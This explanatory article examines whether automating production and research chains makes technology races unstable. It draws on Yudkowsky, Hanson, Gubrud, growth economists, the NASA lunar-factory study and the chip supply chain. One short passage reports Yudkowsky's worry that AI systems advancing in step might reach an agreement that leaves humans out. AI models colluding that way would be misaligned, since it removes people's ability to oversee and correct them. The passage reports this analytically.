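# How automating production chains affects the stability of technology races

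## What is the claim about automated production and unstable races?

States and firms racing to develop a new technology normally face a delay between inventing it and producing it in quantity. They must build factories, find materials and train workers, which gives their rivals time to learn what is coming. Since the 1990s, a handful of writers have argued that races would become much less stable without this delay. It would disappear if machines could rebuild their own production chain, meaning all the steps and inputs needed to make a product, from raw material and energy to machines. The argument was first made about a hypothetical form of nanotechnology and is now mostly about artificial intelligence and robots.

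The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the point with a battery in *Total Nano Domination*, a blog essay of November 2008. Technology news sites regularly report a laboratory battery that performs 50% better than those on sale, but readers never hear of it again because it proves too expensive or too hard to manufacture. In a world where every country can rebuild its equipment at once, the same invention would cause an international crisis. The head of a defence agency would have five minutes with engineers and intelligence officers to work out the new balance of power before all the rival's weapons carried the better battery. Such meetings would happen as often as "amazing breakthrough" articles appear now.

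### Why computing never gave anyone a lasting lead

Computing was the awkward case for this view, and Yudkowsky took it up himself. Computers plainly help to make better computers: programmers use existing software to write new programming tools, and chip designers use theorem-proving software in their work. If it were enough that gains feed further gains, some country or company ought to have run away with the lead decades ago. None did. In his account there was never a "Manhattan moment", a point at which computers gave one country the kind of supremacy that the atomic bomb briefly gave the United States. (Britain's wartime code-breaking machines did give the Allies an edge, but Britain did not turn it into a lasting lead in computers.)

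Yudkowsky attributed this to dependence on outsiders. His example was Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who hoped in the 1960s that better computer tools would help his team build still better tools. A group like Engelbart's writes its own software but buys its chips from a firm such as Intel and its electricity from the local utility. It could build its own chip plant and power station at great expense, but it would struggle to match the suppliers on quality and price. Its fortunes therefore depend on those of its trading partners. More importantly, its improvements directly help only the work it does itself. Better software in Engelbart's laboratory can't improve Intel's chips unless the laboratory shares it, and then Intel's other customers get the better chips too.

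He thought, however, that Engelbart's group would not have taken off even if it had made its own chips and power, because the return from using computers to make computers was too weak. Each improvement led, on average, to less than one further improvement of equal value. The argument therefore requires both making everything in-house and gaining enough from each improvement to keep the process going.

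### What "self-swallowing" means

Yudkowsky thinks molecular manufacturing might meet both conditions. This proposed technology, which the engineer Eric Drexler made famous in the 1980s, would use tiny machines to assemble products, including copies of themselves, from molecules. A car plant relies on many other firms for steel, glass, electronics and machine tools, but a molecular factory would find its parts in its surroundings because atoms, as Yudkowsky put it, are an unlimited supply of perfectly machined spares. If it could make solar cells, it would also have its own energy. Its owners could then grow independently of the world economy and put every gain back into their factory.

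To show the difference, he imagined sending machines back in time. A modern computer sent to 1950, loaded with software but with no record of later history or science, would probably not let anybody take over the world, even if the Soviet Union got it. Nobody in 1950 could have made a second one, because the chip factories did not exist. A molecular factory with a library of designs for power generators and surveillance devices might let its owners take over, because it could make more factories. If they still failed, it would be because they lacked new designs or were too slow to use the ones they had.

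His final variation removes that last obstacle by adding an upload, a hypothetical working copy of a human mind that runs on a computer. The owners would then also have their own research chain, meaning all the inputs needed to find the next improvement, such as researchers, computers, instruments and experiments. With only the production chain, they could build any known design quickly but would have to wait for engineers to think of the next one. If they controlled both chains, they could use each improvement to find the next one sooner.

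This is what Yudkowsky meant by a system that swallows its own supply chain. His summary was that "as optimizers become more self-swallowing, races between them are more unstable". "Optimizer" is his word for anything that searches for ways to reach a goal, whether a company, a state's research programme or a machine. He wrote that he did not really believe in the world of uploads and molecular factories he had sketched, because he expected somebody to build a dangerous AI on such powerful computers first.

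### Three claims in one sentence

The sentence about self-swallowing optimizers contains three claims, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

One claim is that the more of its production and research an actor can do for itself, the faster its gains cascade. A cascade is a run of improvements in which each one helps to produce the next. Yudkowsky had introduced the word a few days earlier in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, where he loosely defined it as "when one thing leads to another", and his first example was the series of changes that separated human brains from those of chimpanzees. A summary that MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Cascades, Cycles, Insight* reposted on the forum LessWrong distinguishes cascades from cycles, in which completing a process causes more of the same process. A molecular factory that copies itself is a cycle, while a better chip that helps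 engineers design a better robot, which in turn builds chip plants more cheaply, is a cascade. Researchers can look for cascades in existing industries by measuring how long a laboratory result takes to reach use and whether each round of improvement makes the next one quicker.

Yudkowsky held that races would become less stable "even if all the actors start out in roughly the same place". Faster progress alone does not imply this, because it need not widen the gap between rivals. Suppose an invention doubles the pace of two rivals whose capabilities grow at the same steady percentage rate. A follower who was six months behind is now three months behind, and the ratio between their capabilities is unchanged. A small lead grows only if being ahead makes the leader progress faster than the follower, and most of that extra progress stays with the leader.

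Yudkowsky allowed that rivals could stay close together if they traded improvements with each other or got most of their research from outside. He treated this as something that someone would have to bring about, since any partner might hold something back.

His claim is a fairly modest comparison. He concluded that a world of self-swallowing systems would start out less stable than ours and would need additional "centripetal forces", things that pull rivals back together, to end up equally safe. "I'm not claiming it's impossible for that world to be stable," he wrote, and he pointed out that the Victorians might have thought a world with intercontinental missiles impossible to keep stable. He attached no probability to the claim and named no level of automation at which the trouble begins. The claim is therefore hard to refute outright, and the useful work is to find out how large each effect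 is.

### Closure, leads and diffusion

Closure is a measurable counterpart to the metaphor of "self-swallowing". It is the share of a production system's inputs, by cost, that the system can make for itself. A plant that needs $100 million worth of machines, materials and energy, and could make $80 million worth of them, has a closure of 80%. Self-sufficiency, which economists call autarky, is the related ability to keep producing without trade. A system with 99% closure may still not be self-sufficient, because the missing 1% may be a computer chip that the whole system needs to run.

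Closure also differs from automation. In the discussion that followed the 2008 essay, the economist Robin Hanson objected that "a high degree of automation need not induce a high degree of local production". Different groups might each automate the work they do best and ship parts to one another. A world of unstaffed factories that all buy from each other would be highly automated, but no single actor in it would have much closure.

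A lead is how far one actor is ahead of another. People state it either in months or as a ratio of capability, and one measure can change while the other stays the same. If capability doubles every *T* months, a lead of *L* months equals a ratio of 2 to the power *L*/*T*. With a doubling every year, a six-month lead means the leader has about 1.4 times the follower's capability. With a doubling every month, it means 64 times, so the follower is in a far worse position even though the lead in months is the same. Readers therefore learn little from a report that a gap has "stayed at six months" unless they also know the pace of progress.

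Diffusion, the spread of a technology to others by sale, publication, copying, hiring or theft, tends to reduce leads. Trade is one channel, though trade in goods and trade in know-how can have different effects. A country that sells machines to a rival but keeps secret how to make them may preserve its lead while the rival comes to depend on the deliveries. If it sells the method, it gives away some of its lead.

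### Three senses of "stable"

A race is stable, in one sense, if a small gap between the rivals shrinks or stays small, and unstable if the gap grows. Military theorists use the word differently. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland applied Cold War strategic theory to molecular manufacturing in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), and he used the theory's two traditional meanings of stability. Arms-race stability means there is no large reward for building up weapons sooner or faster than a rival. Rivals have little reason to surge ahead if any extra effort will only be matched. Crisis stability means there is no large reward for striking first in a confrontation, which is the case when the side that moves second can cancel the first mover's gains.

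These properties can occur separately. During the Cold War, strategists considered missile submarines hidden in the oceans a strong stabilising factor, because an attacker who could not find them had little to gain from a first strike. This remained true while both sides kept improving their arsenals. Two rivals with identical factories may have no gap between them and still fear each other, if whoever starts building an hour earlier wins. A country could also pull far ahead of all others through ordinary economic growth, without adding any weapons.

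Yudkowsky used "unstable" in more than one sense. His defence chief, with five minutes to respond, faces an arms race that may turn into a crisis. Elsewhere in the essay, an actor speeds up its research by 50% and uses that gain to speed it up further before anyone else catches up, so its lead grows. The battery story could be right about military panic even if research leads turn out to shrink.

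### Who has argued what

Gubrud made this claim first, and his concern was war. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* he argued that self-replicating factories would bring instability to "a confrontation between rough equals", because each side would feel pressure to start a full-scale buildup before the other did. The danger he described does not depend on one nation gaining a decisive lead, which he thought unlikely. He also noted that the argument does not require molecular machines, since a production system fully automated by AI would be potentially self-replicating too, though its factories would probably take much longer to copy themselves.

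The main sceptic has been Hanson. In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), he argued that people who write about the future habitually expect far too much self-sufficiency, perhaps because they still picture society as a small tribe that makes what it needs. Worldwide division of labour had made people rich, and he doubted that they would give it up. He described a "local singularity", in which one small group improves its own technology until it can take over everything, and remarked that the world had "not yet seen a technology fitting this description". But in a 2003 mailing-list post, *Social Implications of Nanotech*, he granted that a local factory able to copy itself within a year could give its first developer a large and sudden cost advantage. The size of the advantage would depend on earlier production costs, and its suddenness on how long the factory took to copy itself. Hanson and Yudkowsky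 agreed that full self-replication would matter a great deal, but differed over whether anyone would achieve it ahead of the wider economy and independently of it.

When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the matter in 2008, Hanson observed in *Total Tech Wars* that people can describe any big technology as a war between winners and losers, and that such a war exists as soon as a substantial group believes in it. Anyone who claims that a particular technology must lead to such a war needs to explain why it differs from all the others. Closure is the nearest thing to such an explanation in Yudkowsky's essay, which is one reason to ask how much closure any real actor has.

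In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought restated the problem in terms of national economies. He asked whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. The idea rests on self-reinforcing growth, which is faster than exponential because the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. Davidson thought such growth plausible once machines can do both mental and physical work, though he acknowledged that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth very much. He tentatively concluded that the leader probably could outgrow everyone else, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

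### From molecular factories to AI, robots and chips

Neither molecular manufacturing nor uploads exist, and in 2008 the argument was largely speculation about a distant world. But it does not depend on those technologies. Yudkowsky already called nanotechnology the "simpler and less worrisome case" in a comment under his essay. He expected AI to cascade harder, because an AI that does AI research is working on the means of research. He also expected single insights to matter more, which would widen the gaps between AI projects, and improvements to be harder to exchange between systems built on different designs. He thought that keeping the race level would not make it safe, because several AI systems that advanced in step and traded with one another might still reach an agreement that left humans out.

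Recent work puts the stages in a different order from his 2008 scenario, in which molecular factories came before machine researchers. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Forethought's Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, describes an industrial expansion in three phases. At first AI systems direct human workers, later robots and factories reproduce themselves without human labour, and only at the end does manufacturing reach atomic precision. If the stages come in that order, the argument will first be tested in AI research, in robots that help to build robots, and in the chips that both run on. Davidson notes that essential steps in making the chips take place in different countries, and that no country could take over the whole chain alone without a massive short-term loss of productivity.

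## Why would gains build on each other faster once production is automated?

An improvement, such as a better lathe design, can help to make the next one only after someone has built it into the tools. Automated production could shorten the delay before that happens. It could also raise closure, letting a group apply an improvement it finds to more of its own inputs. The two effects have different limits, and simple arithmetic shows what they are.

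### The delay between an idea and its use

A firm that makes machine tools can use them to build better ones. If each new design needs 10 months of factory building and 2 months of testing, one round of improvement takes a year. If the firm's factories could rebuild themselves overnight, a round would take 2 months and the firm would improve its tools six times faster. Testing, which the firm cannot automate, would then set the limit. Under what computer engineers call Amdahl's law, removing a step that takes up a share *p* of the time makes the whole process 1/(1 − *p*) times faster. Here *p* is 10/12, which gives 6.

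A sixfold gain in speed has a large effect when improvements compound. If each round makes the tools 10% better, they become 1.6 times as good after five years of yearly rounds and 17 times as good after five years of two-month rounds.

The delay would matter much less if the firm did not use its own products. A toy maker that needs a year to get from drawing to shop can still launch a toy every month by keeping twelve projects going at once. Removing the delay would bring each toy to the shop sooner, but it would not increase the number of toys launched each year. The toolmaker can also run twelve projects at once, but each project begins with the tools that exist on the day it starts, so a long delay means that everybody works with old tools.

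### How output depends on closure

Suppose outside suppliers deliver enough parts each month for *F* complete machines. If the machines can make a share *c* of their own parts, each new machine needs only a share 1 − *c* of its parts from outside, so the same deliveries are enough for *F*/(1 − *c*) machines.

| Closure | Bought parts per new machine | Most machines per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | a full set | *F* |
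| 25% | three quarters of a set | 1.33*F* |
| 50% | half a set | 2*F* |
| 90% | a tenth of a set | 10*F* |
| 99% | a hundredth of a set | 100*F* |

These are upper limits because they assume suppliers can switch to making whichever parts are still missing. If the last missing part is a computer chip and chip makers can produce only 100 a month, only 100 new machines can be built a month, no matter how many frames and motors the machines make themselves.

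Raising closure to a level below 100% increases output once, but does not change how fast output grows. With closure fixed at 99% and outside supply growing by 3% a year, the number of new machines also grows by 3% a year. At 100% the formula no longer applies, because the machines need nothing from outside suppliers. Their number can then keep doubling for as long as there is enough material, energy and space. If each machine takes a month to copy itself, one machine becomes 4,096 in a year.

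When closure is measured by cost, it falls as the parts a machine makes itself become cheaper relative to the parts it has to buy. Take a machine with $99 worth of parts that it makes itself and one bought chip worth $1. If making its own parts becomes 100 times cheaper, they cost $0.99 and the chip still costs $1. The machine's closure has fallen from 99% to about 50%, although it makes exactly the same parts as before.

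### Buying the missing parts

The formula has a fixed outside supply, but an actor with something to sell can buy more. Suppose the parts for one machine cost $200,000, the machines can make half of them (50% closure), and each machine earns $10,000 a month from the goods it produces. Ten machines then earn enough each month to buy the other $100,000 of parts for an eleventh, so the stock grows by 10% a month and doubles in just over seven months. With no closure, it would grow by 5% a month and double in about 14 months. At 90% closure, it would grow by 50% a month if making parts took no time away from making goods for sale. Any profitable firm that reinvests its earnings can therefore grow exponentially for a while, even without full closure.

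The firm can't keep growing 10% a month indefinitely, because that would mean a 300-fold increase in five years. Long before then, it would have to cut its prices to find enough buyers, and its demand for parts would drive up their price. Its growth would then depend on how quickly its suppliers could expand, as in the formula. The suppliers might also refuse to sell, a real possibility for anyone who depends on chips. An actor with full closure would face neither problem.

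Trade also substitutes for closure better when the firm wants to make more machines than when it wants to make better ones. Like Engelbart's laboratory, the firm can buy more chips but can't keep an improvement in them to itself.

### When a cascade sustains itself

Yudkowsky compared the cascade of improvements to a nuclear pile, an early type of reactor. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. Physicists use *k* for the average number of further splits that each split causes. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In the comparison, *k* is the number of further gains of equal value that each gain makes possible.

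If *k* is 0.5, one gain leads to another half as large, then one a quarter as large, and so on, for a total of twice the first gain. At 0.9 the total is 10 times the first gain, and at 0.99 it is 100 times. The multiplier is 1/(1 − *k*), the same formula as for closure. If *k* is above 1, the total grows without limit. At 1.1, the gain fifty rounds after the first is 117 times as large.

Delay therefore affects only how fast the cascade runs, while *k* determines whether it dies out. If *k* is 0.9, the cascade adds up to 10 gains whether a round takes a year or a minute, and faster factories only end it sooner. If *k* is 1.1, those fifty rounds take 50 years at one a year but little more than 8 years at one every two months.

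Closure can start one by raising *k* itself. Suppose each improvement makes 1.5 further improvements possible across the whole economy, but only 60% of them concern things that the group makes for itself. The group's own *k* is then 0.9. If it takes over more of its production chain and the share rises to 80%, its *k* becomes 1.2. But if each improvement leads to less than one further improvement across the whole economy, as Yudkowsky believed of computers, even full closure will leave the group's *k* below 1.

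In practice *k* would not stay constant, since researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses an estimate of how quickly this happens in the United States, which implies that research effort growing by 10% a year raises productivity by about 3.2% a year, a return of 0.32. That alone is far too low for a self-sustaining cascade, but an economy can also invest its output in more machines, which creates a second loop. In their model, growth accelerates if the two returns add up to more than 1.

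At present, investment can multiply machines and buildings but not workers. Workers receive about two thirds of national income, so the return on machines and buildings is roughly a third, and the sum is about 0.65. If machines could do everything workers do, investment could multiply the workforce too. Doubling all the inputs would then roughly double output, for a return of 1, and the sum would be 1.32. On this reasoning, replacing human labour takes an economy over the threshold.

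### Twenty-five countries and no decisive morning

Yudkowsky gave the best-known reason to expect one group to pull ahead suddenly, but then argued against it. Suppose 100 groups are working on self-replicating machines and one succeeds a week before the others. A week might seem long enough, because the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas had calculated that some replicators could spread through the whole planet in two days.

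He counters that self-replication comes in degrees. A machine might make 25%, 50%, 90% or 99% of itself and still need "one last expensive computer chip". In his scenario, twenty-five countries are racing, sharing some results and withholding others, and none of them gains the full capability overnight. When the leader's robots can copy themselves from feedstock (materials already purified for them), the others are producing some robots on assembly lines. Slightly later, when the leader's robots can copy themselves from materials in the environment, many of the others have robots that can do it from feedstock. All of the countries still have nuclear missiles, which deter anyone with crude nanotechnology, and none ever gains a sudden military advantage.

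He warned readers not to trust the story too far, because any of its many details could be wrong. The closure formula also points to a weakness. Raising closure from 90% to 99% has gradual effects, but going from 99% to 100% replaces a fixed multiple of outside supply with doubling. How abrupt this would be depends on how long a factory takes to copy itself. A country that reaches 100% three months before its rivals would have time for about ninety doublings if copying takes a day, but less than one if it takes a year.

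### Design and debugging

Yudkowsky argued that a gradual path was believable mainly because engineering would stay hard after manufacturing became easy. A week's lead in replicators would be worth little unless debugged designs for weapons or surveillance devices were already available.

Yudkowsky thought that Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* made properly cautious assumptions about everything except debugging. Drexler assumed that a faulty component fails visibly, immediately and without side effects. Yudkowsky contrasted this with software, where people control every bit and copying a finished program costs almost nothing, yet the industry still needs millions of programmers worldwide to get the bits to do what people want.

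The toolmaker example overstated the speedup because it left out design time. If design takes 24 months, a full round lasts 36 months, and overnight factories shorten it only to 26. The firm then becomes 1.4 times as fast, not six times. Automated production brings the largest gains in industries that already have many good designs but lack the factories to produce them.

### What changes when research is automated too

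If machines did the design work ten times faster than the engineers but construction still took 10 months, a round would take 14.4 months, 2.5 times faster than with no automation. With overnight factories as well, it would take 4.4 months, 8 times faster than with no automation. Multiplying the two separate gains would give only 3.5. Each form of automation speeds up a round by a larger factor when the other is already in place, which is the best argument for considering the production chain and the research chain together.

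Automated research can also accelerate, because each round can shorten the next. In Yudkowsky's scenario, uploads begin at ten thousand times human speed, so an hour gives them about a year of working time. They use that time to reach a hundred thousand times human speed, and the next hour gives them more than ten years. He added that this depends on fast computers arriving before uploads do. If uploads arrived while computers could run them only at a hundredth of human speed, the first group to have them would gain no special advantage.

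Such a process differs from ordinary compounding because each round of improvement also shortens the next. If the first round takes 2 months and each later round is 10% shorter than the one before, the rounds last 2 months, 1.8 months, 1.62 months and so on, and infinitely many of them would fit into 20 months. That result is a sign that the model has left something out. If each round includes a one-month test that cannot be shortened, at most 20 rounds fit into 20 months, and the process goes back to ordinary exponential growth. How much testing slows the process depends on what is being improved. An upload that studies its own software may be able to run its tests on the same computer, while one that designs batteries has to wait for them to charge and discharge.

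Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, derived a similar contrast from the standard equations of growth theory. If machines produce all goods while technology continues to advance, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. If machines do all research, income becomes infinite on a definite date, provided that existing ideas make new ones easier to find. Jones (2025), in a talk with the same title, also separated AI that helps make goods from AI that helps make ideas.

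### The slowest task

Both of those results require machines to do everything, and much of the same 2017 paper explains why anything less could have a far smaller effect. Aghion and colleagues treated production as a set of essential tasks, where plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. They built on the economist William Baumol's observation in the 1960s that industries that improve quickly, such as farming, become a smaller part of the economy, while slowly improving services become a larger part. Overall growth then depends increasingly on the tasks that nobody knows how to improve. These tasks limit a national economy as the two months of testing limited the toolmaker, and the same applies to research. A single jump in the share of research tasks that machines can do raises output but, in their main case, does not change the long-run growth rate.

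Charles Jones, one of the three, has since tried to put numbers on this. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, asked what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. The answer depends on the share *s* of the economy that those tasks make up, and on the elasticity of substitution *σ*, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. With *σ* below 1, output rises by a factor of

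(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)).

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. Unlimited free software would raise national output by about 2% if *σ* is 0.5, and by less if it is 0.3, the value they prefer. Unlimited free cognitive labour, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by 18% at 0.3 and more than triple it at 0.75, so the result depends heavily on *σ*, which nobody has measured well. Jones made a similar calculation in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* and found a gain of 19% when AI replaces all cognitive labour and this makes up half of all inputs, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, illustrates the bottleneck with computers that invert matrices very quickly but still need a person to decide which matrix to invert.

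Erdil and Besiroglu used the same kind of model as Jones and Tonetti but got a very different result. They found that output could rise 100-fold if machines did 90% of tasks almost for free and people still had to do the other 10%. Their *σ* of 0.5 explains only part of the difference. They also let all the workers and equipment from the automated tasks move to the remaining ones, which therefore get ten times the resources. Output would rise only tenfold without that move. Allowing it in Jones and Tonetti's calculation for cognitive labour would raise their figure from 18% to about 78%. Their assumption that workers and equipment stay in place is the better guide to the first few years, since an accountant needs time to retrain as an electrician, but it is too pessimistic over decades.

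Another part of the reply is that if tasks really are essential, the last ones machines take over are worth the most, because they remove the last bottlenecks. Automating 1% of tasks every year would bring slow growth at first and extremely fast growth near the end. Erdil and Besiroglu also found that a lag of a few years in turning investment into AI workers would lower growth only slightly, but they had in mind an economy growing by about 30% a year. The same lag would hinder a cascade with two-month rounds much more. They conceded that the objection could succeed if a quarter of tasks resisted automation and *σ* were about a third. Their formula then gives an eightfold total gain, which could easily be spread over many decades. They gave about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

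Both sides use estimates that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published in 2020 for how hard new ideas are to find, and both accept that full automation leads to explosive growth. They disagree about *σ* and about how long the last human tasks will remain unautomated. The evidence on *σ* is thin. Erdil and Besiroglu took their range of 0.45 to 0.87 from studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. But firms do this partly by automating further tasks, so those studies do not directly measure how well one task can substitute for another.

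Jones and Tonetti simulated two futures in a preliminary paper dated March 2026. They measure how strongly growth feeds on itself, with the same threshold of 1 as Yudkowsky's *k*. If AI continues the past pattern of American business, the measure is 0.95, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be without any acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, the measure is 2.06 and growth explodes, but not until about 2060. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor, who finds much of Jones's work sensible, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because he thinks automation will come sooner. That is three times the rate in Jones and Tonetti's faster future.

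These simulations rest on a weak measurement, because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to estimate which tasks industries had automated and when. If the true pace was half of what ChatGPT estimated, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. A more troubling result is that a cascade could be hard to see coming. In the slower future, an economy that will eventually automate every task and one that never automates the last 3% have growth rates that look the same for about 75 years, even though the first ends in explosive growth and the second in stagnation.

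These figures describe national income, but a technology race may depend on something much narrower. By the formula above, unlimited free software would barely change the growth statistics. Yet Jones warns that an AI with superhuman skill in software engineering could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory, because damage to a single essential link can do great harm. A cascade in one such field would be limited by the slowest step in that field rather than the slowest step in the whole economy.

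## Can one actor make everything it needs?

The owners of a molecular factory would need little besides matter and sunlight, so Yudkowsky could treat full closure as a property of the machine. Firms and states in 2026 depend on mines, chip plants, motor makers and thousands of other suppliers. Any firm or state could take over more of its production chain, but it is less clear what that would cost and which parts would still be missing.

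### Why specialists usually win

Hanson thought the losses from self-sufficiency would deter nearly everyone from attempting it. *Dreams of Autarky* describes how small tribes made almost everything they used until a few centuries ago, before towns, then regions and finally countries specialised. Factories now ship goods across the world that contain parts from other distant places. This is worth the cost of freight because specialists who work close together improve their speciality so much faster. Hanson added that when regions had little contact with one another, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

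In his view, isolated groups become more capable over time, but connected groups improve too and stay far ahead. He did not claim that self-sufficiency was physically impossible. People could build a self-sufficient colony more easily in Antarctica or under the sea than in space, but hardly anybody wants to build one there.

Hanson thought a self-contained molecular factory would be especially hard to build. He estimated that manufacturing made up about 15% of national income, and spending on its machines and buildings about 5%. Control over single atoms would directly reduce only the spending on machines and buildings. To lower the other manufacturing costs, a single device would also have to check its own quality, deal with its waste and recover from its errors without human help. Hanson expected this to require far better AI than existed in 2001.

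In *Whither Manufacturing?*, a December 2008 blog post collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), Hanson wrote that "there is no general law of increasingly local production". He suggested that personal computers had taught people to expect everything to become small and local. Local plants deliver faster and can offer more variety, while big central plants are often cheaper, and politics can favor either.

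One of his reasons is that in plants that process bulk materials, throughput grows roughly with the volume of the equipment, while the cost of building and running it grows with the surface area. Cost therefore rises with the two-thirds power of throughput. A plant with 1,000 times the throughput costs only about 100 times as much, or a tenth as much per unit of output.

An actor that makes everything for itself has to make most things in small quantities. Under the two-thirds rule, the cost of equipment rises with its capacity to the power of two-thirds. If the rule held for all goods, a firm whose plants were a thousandth the size of the world's largest would pay ten times as much for equipment per unit of capacity, while a bloc whose plants were half the size of the largest would pay 26% more. The rule does not hold for all goods, but it suggests that self-sufficiency is far cheaper for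 large actors than for small ones.

Hanson also noted that manufacturers often don't know how they achieve the quality they do. Much of the skill depends on expensive, intelligent workers, and firms have not automated it because they don't know how. Where patents protect them poorly, firms also prefer to sell a part rather than the method for making it, so a newcomer who can buy the part still has to rediscover the method.

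### What Hanson and Yudkowsky left open

Yudkowsky replied with the lesson he drew from Engelbart's laboratory, that a group can improve only the steps it controls. He also pointed out that the typical computer of 2008 did its own hard calculations on general-purpose chips, even though sending the data to distant specialised machines would have cost almost nothing. He conceded that this proved nothing about factories. The comparison is weaker now, because the heaviest computing happens in remote data centres full of specialised AI chips.

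Customers can sometimes improve a supplier's product without owning the supplier. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC all bought shares in ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and helped pay for its research. They got better machines, but each also helped pay for improvements to its competitors' machines, so the example partly supports Yudkowsky.

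Hanson compared how productive isolated and connected groups are, while Yudkowsky compared how fast they improve. Suppose an isolated group starts with a tenth of the world economy's productivity, and the world economy improves by 3% a year. If the group improves by 30% a year, it catches up in ten years. If it improves by 5% a year, it takes 120 years. Yudkowsky gave no reason to think that isolation alone would produce a rate anywhere near 30%, and an isolated group also loses access to what everybody else discovers.

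Hanson said little about governments that would accept being poorer in exchange for security, and he did not think his argument covered every case. In *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* (2007), he repeated his earlier concession about factories that copy themselves, and added that the first owner's advantage would also depend on its development lead and on having product designs ready.

A state can also have high closure without isolating itself. It can keep enough capacity to make its own steel while buying cheaper steel from abroad. It pays for the idle or inefficient plants, much as it pays for an army in peacetime.

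### A factory on the moon

The moon is the one place where freight costs make self-sufficiency attractive, and engineers have worked out in some detail what it would take there. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), self-replicating robots had appeared in popular writing and some technical publications by the late 1970s. In the summer of 1980, a team working for NASA, the American space agency, designed a lunar factory that would build copies of itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, edited by Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), presents the results.

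The chapter *Replicating systems concepts* (1982) describes a lunar factory that would copy itself. A rocket would deliver a 100-tonne "seed", including 12 tonnes of paving robots, 4.4 tonnes of mining robots and 4 tonnes of mobile assembly robots. The seed would use lunar soil and sunlight to make a second factory within a year. If every factory made another each year, there would be 1,024 after ten years. The factory would be remotely controlled and reprogrammable, so people on Earth would still do some of the thinking.

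The team hoped for full closure but could not demonstrate it, and argued only that it was plausible. To prove it, they would have had to list every part in the factory and show that the factory could make each one in the right quantity within the year. Earlier studies had estimated that non-replicating production in space could reach 90–96% closure. The remaining 4–10% were what engineers call "vitamin parts", which are light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

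Even if only a few per cent of each factory's weight has to come from Earth, the total becomes large as the factories multiply. A new 100-tonne factory would need 4 to 10 tonnes of imported parts, or 4–10% of its weight. In the tenth year, when 512 factories build 512 more, Earth would have to send about 2,000 to 5,000 tonnes.

Measuring closure by weight also overstates self-sufficiency on Earth, where freight is cheap and microelectronics are expensive. Suppose a factory makes 96 tonnes of its own parts, which cost $10 a kilogram, and imports the other 4 tonnes, which cost $1,000 a kilogram. It makes 96% of itself by weight but only 19% by cost. More than forty years later, nobody has built even a small version of the lunar factory, and microelectronics remain the hardest vitamin part to replace.

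### The chip chain

No country makes advanced computer chips by itself. The hardest machine to make in the chain, sold only by ASML, prints circuit patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, including mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both in Germany, and a light source that ASML's subsidiary developed in California. Chip plants also need American and Japanese machines for etching, coating and inspection, and light-sensitive chemicals, mostly from Japan.

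TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, mainly in Taiwan. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that feed them data quickly. Three firms make nearly all of it.

China has the strongest reason to replace these suppliers, because American and allied export controls deny it the best machines. This was its position at the end of 2025:

| Step | Main makers | China's substitute |
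|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | A prototype that had made no working chips |
| Most advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan), with Samsung (South Korea) and Intel (United States) behind | SMIC, five years or more behind TSMC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT, still preparing for mass production |

SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has got further than many observers expected. It uses an older generation of ASML machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and spoils more chips. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone whose processor SMIC had made with a process comparable to the one TSMC introduced in 2018. By late 2025 SMIC had improved that process but had not matched the one TSMC introduced in 2020, and TSMC had since introduced two newer generations.

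Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype lithography machine that could generate extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Chinese government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took almost two decades to go from its first EUV prototype in 2001 to commercial chips. A follower can go faster because it knows the method works and can hire people who have done it.

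Reuters also reported that month that Chinese authorities were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic firms, with exceptions for advanced production lines. Half is a substantial share for an industry that recently bought almost all its best tools abroad. But China is less self-sufficient than that share suggests, because Chinese machines contain foreign parts and the exceptions cover the foreign machines that are hardest for China to replace.

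Dan Wang's essay *How Technology Grows (a restatement of definite optimism)* explains why money alone does not quickly close gaps in what a country can make. Much industrial knowledge is experience gained on the factory floor, and it is lost when firms and factories close. American manufacturing employment fell from nearly 20 million in 1979 to about 12 million when he wrote the essay. A country that wants to take back an industry has to train people to run it, unless AI can acquire the same experience faster. Nobody has yet shown that AI can do this for a leading-edge chip plant.

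### Robots that build robots

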